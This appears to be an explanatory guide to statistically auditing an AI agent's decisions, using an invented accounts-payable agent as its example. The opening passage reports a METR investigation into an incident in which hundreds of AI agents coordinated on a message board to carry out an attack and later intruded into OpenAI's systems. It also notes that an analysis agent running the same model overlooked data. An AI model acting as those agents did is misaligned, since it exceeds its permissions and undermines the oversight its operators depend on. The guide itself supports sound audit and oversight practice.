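There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the analysis, including the tracing of messages, to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. While preparing an early figure, one of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and METR didn't notice for some time. METR found no case of the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have detected one. An auditor who uses software this way should count the records that went into each analysis as well as the records received.

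Despite these problems, the records were good enough to establish the broad course of events. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Almost all of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing activity would have to be very unusual to change these findings, though it could easily include a few serious acts that nobody has found.

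The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, dates OpenAI chose, so it left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. METR adds that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

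## Sampling decisions

Once the payables auditor has a complete list of the agent's approvals, somebody has to reassess whether each invoice should have been paid. If that takes 20 minutes per invoice (an invented figure), checking all 45,600 approvals would take 15,200 hours. Auditors therefore usually check a sample and calculate what they can infer about the rest.

### The list to draw from

The External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard on audit sampling, defines the population as the full set of items about which the auditor wants to reach a conclusion. The auditor must obtain evidence that this set is complete because, as the PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains, a sample of recorded items can't reveal items that nobody recorded. These standards are for audits of accounts, but the reasoning applies equally well to an AI agent's decisions.

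The payables auditor has already reconciled the agent's approvals with the bank's payments, so the list of 45,600 doesn't depend on the agent's records alone. The auditor examines the unmatched payments one by one and samples from the list.

A sample of the 2,400 held invoices could show that the agent holds too many good invoices, but not how often it approves bad ones, because wrongly approved invoices never reach a clerk. Management may suggest sampling the held invoices instead because clerks have already reviewed them and the paperwork is in order. Even if the auditor rechecked all 2,400 and found no mistakes, the error rate among the approvals would still be unknown.

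The same problem arises when people review only the decisions in which an AI system has low confidence. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of this arrangement, in which reviewers learn whether a decision was wrong only if they review it, so all the remaining errors are in unreviewed decisions. An agent may well be very confident in its decision on a convincing forged invoice. Reviewing doubtful cases is a sensible control, but an auditor testing it has to sample the confident cases too.

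The auditor should draw the sample from the whole quarter with a random number generator, and record the generator's starting value so that a colleague can repeat the draw. Both standards also let auditors pick items by judgement, but the calculations below don't work for such samples because they require each item to have a known chance of selection.

### How many approvals to check

Before drawing the sample, the auditor has to define an exception, which here is the approval of an invoice that the company shouldn't have paid as submitted. A missing delivery scan doesn't by itself make an approval an exception, since the goods may have arrived anyway.

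Suppose that a share *p* of all approvals is wrong. As with the planted invoices, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the true rate is as high as *p*. For a confidence level *C*, that means (1 − *p*)^*n* must be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives the sample size, which the auditor rounds up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

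At 95% confidence and a rate of 1%, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 approvals.

| Error rate to rule out | Wrong approvals at that rate | Sample needed, if it contains no exceptions | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,280 | 59 | 20 |
| 1% | 456 | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 2,995 | 998 |

If the true failure rate were 1% or more, an auditor would have at most a 5% chance of finding no failures in a sample of 299. This doesn't mean that a clean sample gives a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", gives nearly the same limit by dividing three by the sample size.

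The size of the population hardly affects how many cases an auditor needs to sample unless the population is very small, so 299 cases would also be enough for 4 million approvals. Sampling therefore suits audits of AI systems, which often make far more decisions than a person could.

Choosing which deviation rate to rule out is the hard part. PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a control might tolerate deviations in 5% of cases or fewer, and its example is a sample of 60 items with no deviations. For the payables agent, 5% would be 2,280 wrong approvals in a quarter. A limit of 1% seems more reasonable for a system that handles this many payments, and the board may want a lower one.

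Requiring a sample to have no exceptions will also fail many good systems. If only 0.2% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 299 has a 45% chance of including at least one exception. An auditor who checks 628 approvals can accept up to two exceptions and still rule out an error rate of 1%. A system with a 0.2% error rate would pass this larger test about 87% of the time.

### When the sample contains exceptions

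Suppose the auditor checks 299 approvals and finds two exceptions. The best estimate of the error rate is 2/299, or 0.67%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The Clopper-Pearson (exact binomial) method gives an upper limit, which is the true rate at which the chance of finding two or fewer exceptions falls to 5%.

If the true exception rate were 2.09%, the chance of finding no exceptions in 299 approvals would be 0.18%, the chance of finding one would be 1.15%, and the chance of finding two would be 3.67%. These add up to 5%, so the upper limit is about 2.1%. For the whole quarter, the estimate is about 305 wrong approvals and the upper limit is about 950. Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval, which would end at 2.4% here. An auditor who only wants to know whether the rate is too high should ask for the one-sided limit.

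In a small sample, the limit rises quickly as exceptions are found. One exception among 60 items raises it to 7.7%, so the auditor can no longer rule out an exception rate of 5%.

If the auditor can't test a sampled approval, perhaps because the delivery record has disappeared, the auditor normally counts it as an exception under both standards. Replacing it with an approval whose paperwork survived would bias the sample towards well-documented payments, which are probably the better ones.

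Engineers often describe an exception as a one-off they have since fixed. XRB allows auditors to treat a deviation as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after additional work has made them highly certain that it isn't representative. This standard is hard to meet for a language model, because the engineers usually can't say exactly why the model made the mistake. Fixing the mistake also doesn't change how many wrong approvals the agent made last quarter.

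### Strata and weights

Wrongly approving a large invoice costs more than wrongly approving a small one, so the auditor may want to check a larger share of the large invoices. The auditor can do this with stratified sampling, which means dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each.

| Stratum | Approvals | Sampled | Wrong | Rate in sample | Estimated wrong approvals |
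|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value invoices | 1,600 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 32 |
| Other invoices | 44,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 220 |
| All approvals | 45,600 | 400 | 5 | | 252 |

In this invented sample, five of the 400 approvals are wrong, or 1.25% of the sample. To estimate the agent's error rate, the auditor has to weight each stratum by its size, because high-value invoices make up half of the sample but only 3.5% of all approvals. Each sampled high-value invoice represents eight approvals and each of the others represents 220, so the estimate is 252 wrong approvals out of 45,600, or 0.55%.

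That figure understates the uncertainty. A cautious way to get an overall 95% limit is to calculate a 97.5% limit for each stratum, convert each to a number of approvals, and add them. The limits are about 5.0% for the high-value invoices and 2.75% for the others, which together come to roughly 1,290 approvals, or 2.8% of the total. If the auditor had drawn all 400 approvals at random from the whole list and found two exceptions, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

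This auditor took half of the sample from the 1,600 high-value invoices, and so learned a lot about them but less about the overall error rate. That is a good choice if those invoices account for most of the money. If the board mainly wants to know how often the agent makes mistakes, most of the sample should come from the ordinary invoices.

### Selecting by value or by risk

Auditors can also sample euros instead of invoices. Suppose the approvals total €91.2 million and the auditor wants to select 300 euros. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first €304,000, takes every 304,000th euro after that, and checks the invoice that contains each one. A €30,400 invoice has a 10% chance of selection, and a €304 invoice has a 0.1% chance. Any invoice of €304,000 or more is always selected.

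Sampling by euro rather than by invoice lets the auditor estimate how much of the money is wrong. If the agent approved €10,000 for work worth €8,000, each euro on that invoice counts as 20% wrong. However, such a sample rarely includes small invoices, so a dishonest supplier who submits hundreds of them could escape notice. The auditor can reduce this risk by also drawing an ordinary random sample of small invoices.

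In risk-targeted selection, the auditor checks approvals that look suspicious, such as those for new suppliers or recently changed bank accounts. This is usually the quickest way to find errors, and self-reports can help. But if 12 of the 100 most suspicious approvals are wrong, the auditor has learned only that the overall error rate is above zero.

The auditor can target suspicious approvals and still estimate the overall error rate if every approval has a known chance of being chosen. Suppose 1,000 approvals look suspicious and each has a 1 in 10 chance, while each of the other 44,600 has a 1 in 223 chance. If the auditor finds 12 wrong approvals in the suspicious group's sample and one in the other, the estimated total is 12 × 10 + 1 × 223 = 343 wrong approvals, or 0.75% of all 45,600.

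*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for audits in which an AI system has scored every transaction. The auditor can use the scores to choose which transactions to check next, and adjusts each result for its chance of selection. Inaccurate scores may mean more checking, but the conclusion remains valid. The scores can come from any source, so the payables auditor could even use the agent's own confidence scores, as long as the invoices it was confident about can still be selected.

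One approach is to choose part of the sample at random and target the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends this for companies where AI systems do research, so that the companies can track trends. According to its calculations, 17 random audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the research would fail an audit, but about a 16% chance if only 1% would.

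### One mistake, many invoices

A model that misreads a new invoice layout will probably do so every time the layout appears, whereas a clerk who misreads one invoice may well read the next one correctly. For example, if one supplier sent 310 invoices in a new layout, the model might get the amount wrong on nearly all of them.

Invoices from one supplier tend to be right or wrong together. The limits given above still hold if the auditor draws individual invoices at random from the whole quarter. But if the auditor draws them in groups, for example by choosing 30 suppliers at random and checking ten invoices from each, the 300 invoices contain less information than 300 drawn individually.

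The usual measure of the loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike cases in the same group are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different groups, and 1 if every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

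If a sample of 300 invoices has ten from each supplier, and errors within a supplier have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the sample gives about as much information as 158 independent invoices. With a correlation of 1, it gives only as much as 30. If the sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 1.0% without clustering, 1.9% with a correlation of 0.1, and 9.5% with a correlation of 1.

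Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the exact binomial method requires a whole number of independent trials, so an auditor shouldn't enter an effective sample size into it. Kaur recommends reporting the limit from this method together with one from a model that allows for clustering. An auditor who has found no errors can't measure whether errors cluster, so the auditor has to assume a correlation or take one from an earlier audit.

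Correlation among answers can greatly reduce the information in a sample. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, put each of 120 questions to four models five times. The correlation among answers to the same question was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers contained about as much information as 407 independent ones. Payables auditors would have the same problem if they generated 2,400 test invoices from 120 templates.

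Once the auditor has found enough errors, they can measure the clustering directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that adjusts the margin of error for how similar the results are within each group. If all the results in a group are identical, the group counts as one observation.

When exceptions cluster, one can lead the auditor to many others. If both exceptions in the sample of 299 involve the new layout, the auditor can follow XRB's suggestion and check every invoice with that feature, which would identify all 310 cases. The other 297 sampled approvals contain no exceptions, which suggests a limit of about 1.0% for the rest of the population. That limit is somewhat optimistic because the auditor separated the layout from the rest only after seeing the errors. A fresh sample of the remaining invoices would be safer.

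### Decisions that change from run to run

The agent may decide differently if it sees the same invoice again, so some of its correct decisions may have been lucky. If it would approve a particular forged invoice three times out of ten but happened to hold it last quarter, that invoice doesn't count towards the quarter's error rate.

Auditors can look for such cases by running the same invoices several times in a copy of the system that can't make payments. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the intraclass correlation to separate variation between cases from the agent's inconsistency on the same case. For the payables company, a high correlation would mean that the agent's errors depend mostly on the invoice, so fixing how it handles certain invoices might remove most of the errors.

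The auditor should compare both the agent's verdicts and its actions across runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) makes this argument about medical agents, where measures of agreement can miss an order that the agent sent to the wrong place or never issued. The payables agent could approve an invoice in all ten runs but enter a different bank account in one.

Rerunning the system on the same invoices is no substitute for checking more invoices. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth only between one and two independent ratings. Even for the model whose ratings varied most, ten ratings were worth 1.81 independent ratings and twenty were worth only 1.89.

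Auditors who receive a vendor's test results should ask what each percentage is a percentage of. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, generated five responses to each, and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had at least one response that it judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Nobody outside the company can work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which is the figure users would care about because they receive individual responses.

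### When the model changes during the quarter

If the vendor replaces the model at the end of the sixth week, a random sample of 299 approvals will include about 138 from the old version and 161 from the new one. A clean sample still supports a limit of 1% for the whole quarter, but the separate limits are about 2.1% for the old version and 1.8% for the new one.

The auditor can draw conclusions about the agent now in use only from the 161 approvals made by the new version. To lower the limit for that version to 1%, the auditor would have to check another 138 of its approvals.

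The auditor may not know about every change, since a vendor could advertise one model and quietly answer some requests with a cheaper one. *SLICE* (2026) describes a way to detect this by asking the model for random output. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and the numbers they give too often differ from model to model. The study tested two models, and each one's most common reply was one the other almost never gave, so even a single reply was strong evidence of which model had produced it.

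The payables company could send a few such requests every day through the connection the agent uses. This would help with future quarters but not the one that just ended. The test also requires samples from the models in question, and a vendor that recognised the requests could send them to the advertised model.

### Failures too rare to sample

The formula requires an error-free sample of 29,956 approvals to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000. That is slightly more than a list of 45,600 requires, because the auditor never draws the same approval twice. But the auditor would still have to check about 45% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five wrong approvals.

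The auditor also learns less from a clean sample when failures are rarer. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 independent tests without a failure cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, an auditor who initially thought both equally likely should still give the higher rate a 44% chance after the same result.

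The limits of sampling matter most when a single failure could be disastrous. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that if the harm from one event has no upper limit, no sample can put a limit on the expected harm. An event too unlikely for any test to detect could still account for most of it.

A company can limit the harm from rare and severe failures. Suppose the payables company's bank refuses any transfer above €100,000 unless two people have signed it, and also caps the total for each day. The company then knows the most money it can lose in a day if the agent acts alone, and the auditor can test both limits at the bank. For these failures, testing the limits is probably a better use of the auditor's time than checking another thousand invoices.

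### Checking continuously

Management may want to know about problems before the end of the quarter. Auditors could test a new batch of approvals every week and raise the alarm if the result would be surprising for an acceptable agent, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 13 weekly tests have a 49% chance of producing at least one.

The usual limits assume that the auditor chose the sample size in advance, so they do not hold if the auditor keeps adding cases and stops as soon as the result looks convincing.

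Sequential tests avoid this by treating evidence like winnings in a fair game. Suppose the auditor wants to disprove the claim that at least 1% of approvals are wrong.

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each check, the auditor fixes what the bet will pay. Here, a correct approval multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2.
3. The auditor checks a randomly chosen approval and updates the stake.
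4. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim and can stop.

If exactly 1% of the approvals are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.00808 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the auditor has no expected gain. If more than 1% are wrong, the auditor loses on average. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the auditor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every invoice and stop at any time without raising the risk of a wrong conclusion above 5%.

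With these bets, the auditor needs 373 correct approvals in a row, compared with 299 in a fixed sample. Each wrong approval adds about 200 checks but doesn't force the auditor to start again. With a bolder bet that paid 1/0.99 for each correct approval, the stake would reach 20 after 299 correct approvals, but the first wrong one would reduce it to zero.

The auditor can run an alarm alongside this test by betting against the claim that at most 1% of the approvals are wrong. One possible bet triples the stake for each wrong approval and reduces it by about 2% for each correct one. A fourth wrong approval within the first 72 checks would set off the alarm.

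*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses such bets to test whether a model treats two groups equally. At the payables company, the groups could be small and large suppliers. The auditor takes one invoice from each group and bets that the agent is more likely to hold the small supplier's. If the auditor bets half of the stake and the agent holds only the small supplier's invoice, the stake grows by half. If the agent holds only the large supplier's, the stake shrinks by half. If it holds both or neither, the stake stays the same. The auditor can change the size and direction of the bet as evidence accumulates, but only before seeing the next pair.

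On credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches. Without a correction, the repeated tests gave far too many false alarms. Halving the permitted error rate with each new batch mostly solved that problem, but the tests then took longer than betting to detect real differences. Halving the size of a difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it.

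The method also works if the model changes partway through, though it may miss a short-lived difference. To investigate one bad week, an auditor would do better to sample that week separately.

Election auditors use closely related methods. *RiLACS* (2021) describes audits in which officials draw ballots until the range of plausible results supports the announced outcome. If that outcome is wrong, the chance of confirming it stays below a limit the officials set in advance. The payables auditor, who also draws from a finite list, could use the same calculations.

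In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) later extended betting to auditors who keep changing which kinds of case they test, to find any sizeable group on which the system performs badly. The researchers tried this on a system that extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

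Some of these tests reached a conclusion after about 20 cases, but they show only whether a weak group exists, not how often the system fails on average. Zhou and colleagues also found that systems with real weaknesses often passed when the auditor had a poor strategy for finding them. If the payables auditor never checks invoices in foreign currencies, a pass gives little assurance about those invoices.

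Auditors can run sequential tests even if they see only a system's final decisions. According to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), they can also use richer outputs such as scores, but a test based on these is only a proxy for a test of the decisions.

### Checking every approval

Software can compare all 45,600 approvals with their orders and delivery scans in minutes. For questions a program can answer, such as whether the amounts agree, checking every approval is clearly better than sampling. It leaves no sampling error and can find a single bad payment that a sample of 299 would almost certainly miss.

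The PCAOB warns that an auditor may check every transaction and still miss an important error, because the procedure was unsuitable or the auditor didn't recognise what it had found. When a cleaning invoice has no delivery scan, a matching program can't tell whether the cleaners did the work or somebody in purchasing invented the order. If the program reads the wrong field, it will do so on every invoice.

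The auditor can check the program with a sample. Suppose it flags 600 approvals and passes 45,000. The auditor examines all 600, which takes 200 hours, then draws 299 at random from those that passed. If all 299 are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the passed approvals are wrong. Nearly 450 could still be wrong, but without this sample the auditor would have no upper limit on the number of errors among them.

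A second AI model could review the invoices that require interpretation. Its error count isn't reliable by itself, but auditors can correct it with a random sample. Suppose the model flags 1.1% of all approvals as wrong. The auditors check 300 random approvals by hand and find five wrong, while the model had flagged only three of the 300. The difference of two in 300 adds about 0.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is about 1.8%.

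If the model nearly always agreed with the auditors, this correction would be small and fairly precise, so a modest sample would give a good estimate. Shekhar and colleagues use a more sophisticated version that learns how much weight to give the scores and ignores them if they are useless. All of this assumes that the people checking the sample get the right answer, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

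## Deciding whether each sampled decision was right

To judge a sampled approval, the payables auditor needs a reference answer, meaning the answer the agent should have given. Mistakes in the reference answers directly affect the measured error rate. If reviewers wrongly fault 3% of good approvals, they will report an error rate of about 3% for an agent that never makes a mistake.

### Where reference answers come from

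Auditors can check a sampled decision by making it again themselves, having a program apply a rule, waiting for later events, or asking an expert. The costs below are invented.

| Method | Cost per approval | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-performance from source documents | 20 minutes | Convincing forgeries; the auditor's own slips |
| Rule check by a program | Almost nothing, after a few days of programming | Everything outside the rule; mistakes in the rule |
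| Later outcome, such as a returned payment or a successful appeal | Very little, but months of waiting | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| Expert review | An hour of a specialist's time | Questions on which experts disagree |

To re-perform the decision on invoice 31,207, the auditor opens the supplier's original PDF, finds the purchase order as it stood that day, gets the delivery scan from the warehouse, and decides whether to approve or hold the invoice. The auditor looks up what the agent did only after making this decision. Reading through the agent's steps and agreeing with each one is quicker, but it leads the auditor to the documents the agent opened. If the agent never checked for an earlier payment, the auditor may not think of it either.

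An approval can be consistent with the documents and still be a mistake. If somebody in the warehouse scanned a delivery that never arrived, the agent was right to approve the payment, but the company shouldn't have paid. This still counts as an exception, but it helps to record both whether the agent decided correctly from the documents and whether the company owed the money, because the company needs to fix the warehouse's controls and not the agent.

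A rule check gives the same answer every time, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it covers only what its author wrote into it. The author may also share a misunderstanding with the people who configured the agent. If they all think company policy lets suppliers charge 5% more than the order, when the limit is really 2%, the check will pass the same overcharges as the agent.

Later outcomes are persuasive because they usually come from outsiders with money at stake. If a bank returns a payment because the account doesn't exist, something was wrong with the account number. But most wrong payments don't come back, so the auditor can't assume a payment was correct because it wasn't returned.

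Experts are most useful when no document can show whether the decision on an invoice was right, as with a plumber's bill for an emergency repair. The obvious expert may be the purchasing manager who agreed the price or the person who wrote the agent's instructions, but neither should review the decision.

It makes sense to run the rule check on every approval, re-perform the sampled ones, and send the difficult cases to an expert. The auditor can then use outcomes to check the reviewers. If a supplier later returns a payment that a reviewer passed, the auditor should find out what the reviewer overlooked.

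### Hiding the agent's answer

Reviewers who see a system's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product didn't exist, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work.

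Training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases or ignore them. Doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

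The effect also appears in office work. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates from résumés. They chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates without AI advice, but when a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

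Reviewers shouldn't see the agent's explanation either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Gies Business' *Study* (2025) similarly found that auditors relied more on learning algorithms when the task was hard to predict. This is a problem for an audit because the difficult invoices most need a second opinion.

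The size of automation bias varies a good deal. In an experiment with pathologists' work, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but appeared to make it more severe. Auditors can also be biased against AI. *Evidence specificity and auditors heuristic responses to human and non human specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites early evidence that auditors discounted contradictory evidence more heavily when they believed it came from an AI system rather than a human specialist. In both cases, knowing the source of an answer changes how the reviewer judges the evidence.

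In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%. That difference wasn't significant, which might seem to show that blinding is unnecessary, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

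But the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following its advice would usually have helped them. An auditor, however, is trying to find the system's errors. A reviewer who copies the decisions of a payables agent that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but will never find any of the agent's errors.

After the reviewer has recorded an answer, the auditor can reasonably reveal the agent's answer and let the reviewer reconsider. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. A payables reviewer, for example, might learn of a credit note they had overlooked. The auditor should keep both answers and ask for the document that justifies any change.

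If the reviewers see only invoices that the agent approved, they will know its decision on every one. To keep them blind to its decisions, the auditor can mix in some invoices that the agent held and some with planted errors, without revealing how many. Someone also has to remove approval stamps, payment confirmations and e-mails in which suppliers thank the company for paying.

The same research bears on human review of the system's output, which management may cite as a control. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters' shortlists on a measure of gender fairness, where higher scores are fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, the candidates that recruiters picked from them scored 0.791, and searches that recruiters made without the AI scored 0.813. However, searches that recruiters made after seeing the recommendations scored highest, so the study doesn't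 show that recruiters would do better without the AI.

### When reviewers disagree

Some questions have one right answer, such as whether an invoice is for 100 chairs or 120, but others may not, such as whether a plumber charged a fair price. People disagree even about simple questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of sentences from a collection built for studying disagreement. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Only 179 pairs got the same answer from at least 80 people.

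For decisions that require judgement, two people should review each case separately. Suppose two payables reviewers examine 299 approvals. They both pass 285 and both fault four, so they agree on 289 cases, or 96.7%. Of the other ten, the first reviewer alone faults six and the second alone faults four.

This sounds better than it is, because two reviewers who rarely fault anything will agree most of the time by chance. The first reviewer faulted 3.3% of the approvals and the second 2.7%. If they had chosen those approvals at random, they would still have agreed on 94.2% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

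kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.967 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works with more than two reviewers, has the same value here. Kohli treats an alpha below 0.667 as only moderate agreement.

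Reviewers can agree much more closely when they have a detailed scoring guide. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, two doctors graded every answer using criteria that experts had drawn up, without knowing how the answer had been produced. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The auditor needs a rule for settling disagreements between reviewers, such as the ten disputed approvals, and should write it before anyone reviews a case. For example, a third reviewer could read both reviewers' reasons, without their names or the agent's answer, and decide. Letting the two reviewers talk until they agree avoids the need for a third, but the more senior one may prevail because of rank. The auditor should measure the reviewers' agreement before any such discussion.

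If the third reviewer can't decide either, the auditor can report the result twice, counting the disputed decisions first as correct and then as exceptions. If all ten disputes remain unresolved, the sample contains 4 to 14 exceptions, or 1.3% to 4.7%. When many disputes concern the same sentence in the purchasing policy, the policy is probably too vague, and it would be unfair to blame the agent for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

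### Outcomes that never arrive

A company that rejects a job applicant never learns how well that person would have done the job. Suppose a hiring system accepts 200 of 1,000 applicants, and a year later 170 of them are doing well. The system was right about 85% of the people it accepted. Nobody knows how many of the other 800 would have done well, so the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right could be anywhere between 17% and 97%.

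Appeals narrow this range only slightly. If 40 rejected applicants appeal and 16 win, the auditor knows that at least 16 of the 800 rejections (2%) were wrong. The 40% success rate doesn't apply to the other 760, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. Applicants who don't know they can appeal are missing from the appeal figures.

Auditors can learn more about rejected applications in two main ways. Reviewers can assess a random sample without knowing the system's decisions, which shows whether qualified people would have made the same choices but not how the applicants would have performed. Or the company can let a small random share of rejected applicants go forward and record how they actually do. This is expensive, and it would be unacceptable where a wrong acceptance could injure someone.

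For the payables agent, outcomes are missing for approved invoices. Clerks examine the held invoices, so the company eventually finds out whether those were good. It learns about a wrongly approved invoice only if somebody objects, and an overpaid supplier has little reason to object. If nine payments were returned in the quarter, the company would know only that at least nine of the 45,600 approvals were wrong.

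The payables auditor is still better off than the auditor of the hiring system. The orders, delivery scans and bank records exist, so the payables auditor can re-perform the decisions and answer most of the questions that outcomes don't, whereas nothing in a rejected applicant's file shows how the person would have done in the job.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss some wrong approvals and fault some good ones. Sensitivity is the share of wrong approvals that they flag, and specificity is the share of right approvals that they pass. The flagged rate therefore has two parts:

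flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose reviewers flag 6% of the sampled approvals as wrong, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true error rate is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. Out of 1,000 approvals, about 39 are wrong, and the reviewers catch about 31 of them. They also flag about 29 of the 961 correct ones, so nearly half of the 60 flags are false alarms.

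When errors are rare, the result depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the specificity were 0.99, the true rate would be 6.3%, and if it were 0.95, only 1.3%. Changing the sensitivity to 0.70 or 0.90 would give 4.5% or 3.4%, a much smaller difference. If the reviewers had flagged 2% of the approvals, the formula would give a negative rate. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the assumed specificity is too low.

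The correction is nearly useless when reviewers are barely better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. With a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.60, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points.

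An auditor can measure the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity by planting errors. The auditor takes 50 invoices that the company was right to pay and changes one detail in each invoice's documents, such as the quantity delivered or the bank account. The auditor mixes these with 200 unchanged invoices that a separate team has carefully checked, and gives them all to the reviewers along with the real sample. If the reviewers find 40 of the 50 errors, their sensitivity is 0.80. If they wrongly flag six of the 200 clean invoices, their specificity is 0.97.

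These estimates come from small numbers, so the auditor has to include their uncertainty. If the reviewers flagged 18 of 300 real approvals (6%), a rough 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 8.5%. Testing the reviewers on more clean invoices would narrow the interval, but adding more planted errors would hardly help because sensitivity has so little influence here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a method for choosing how many test cases of each kind to use.

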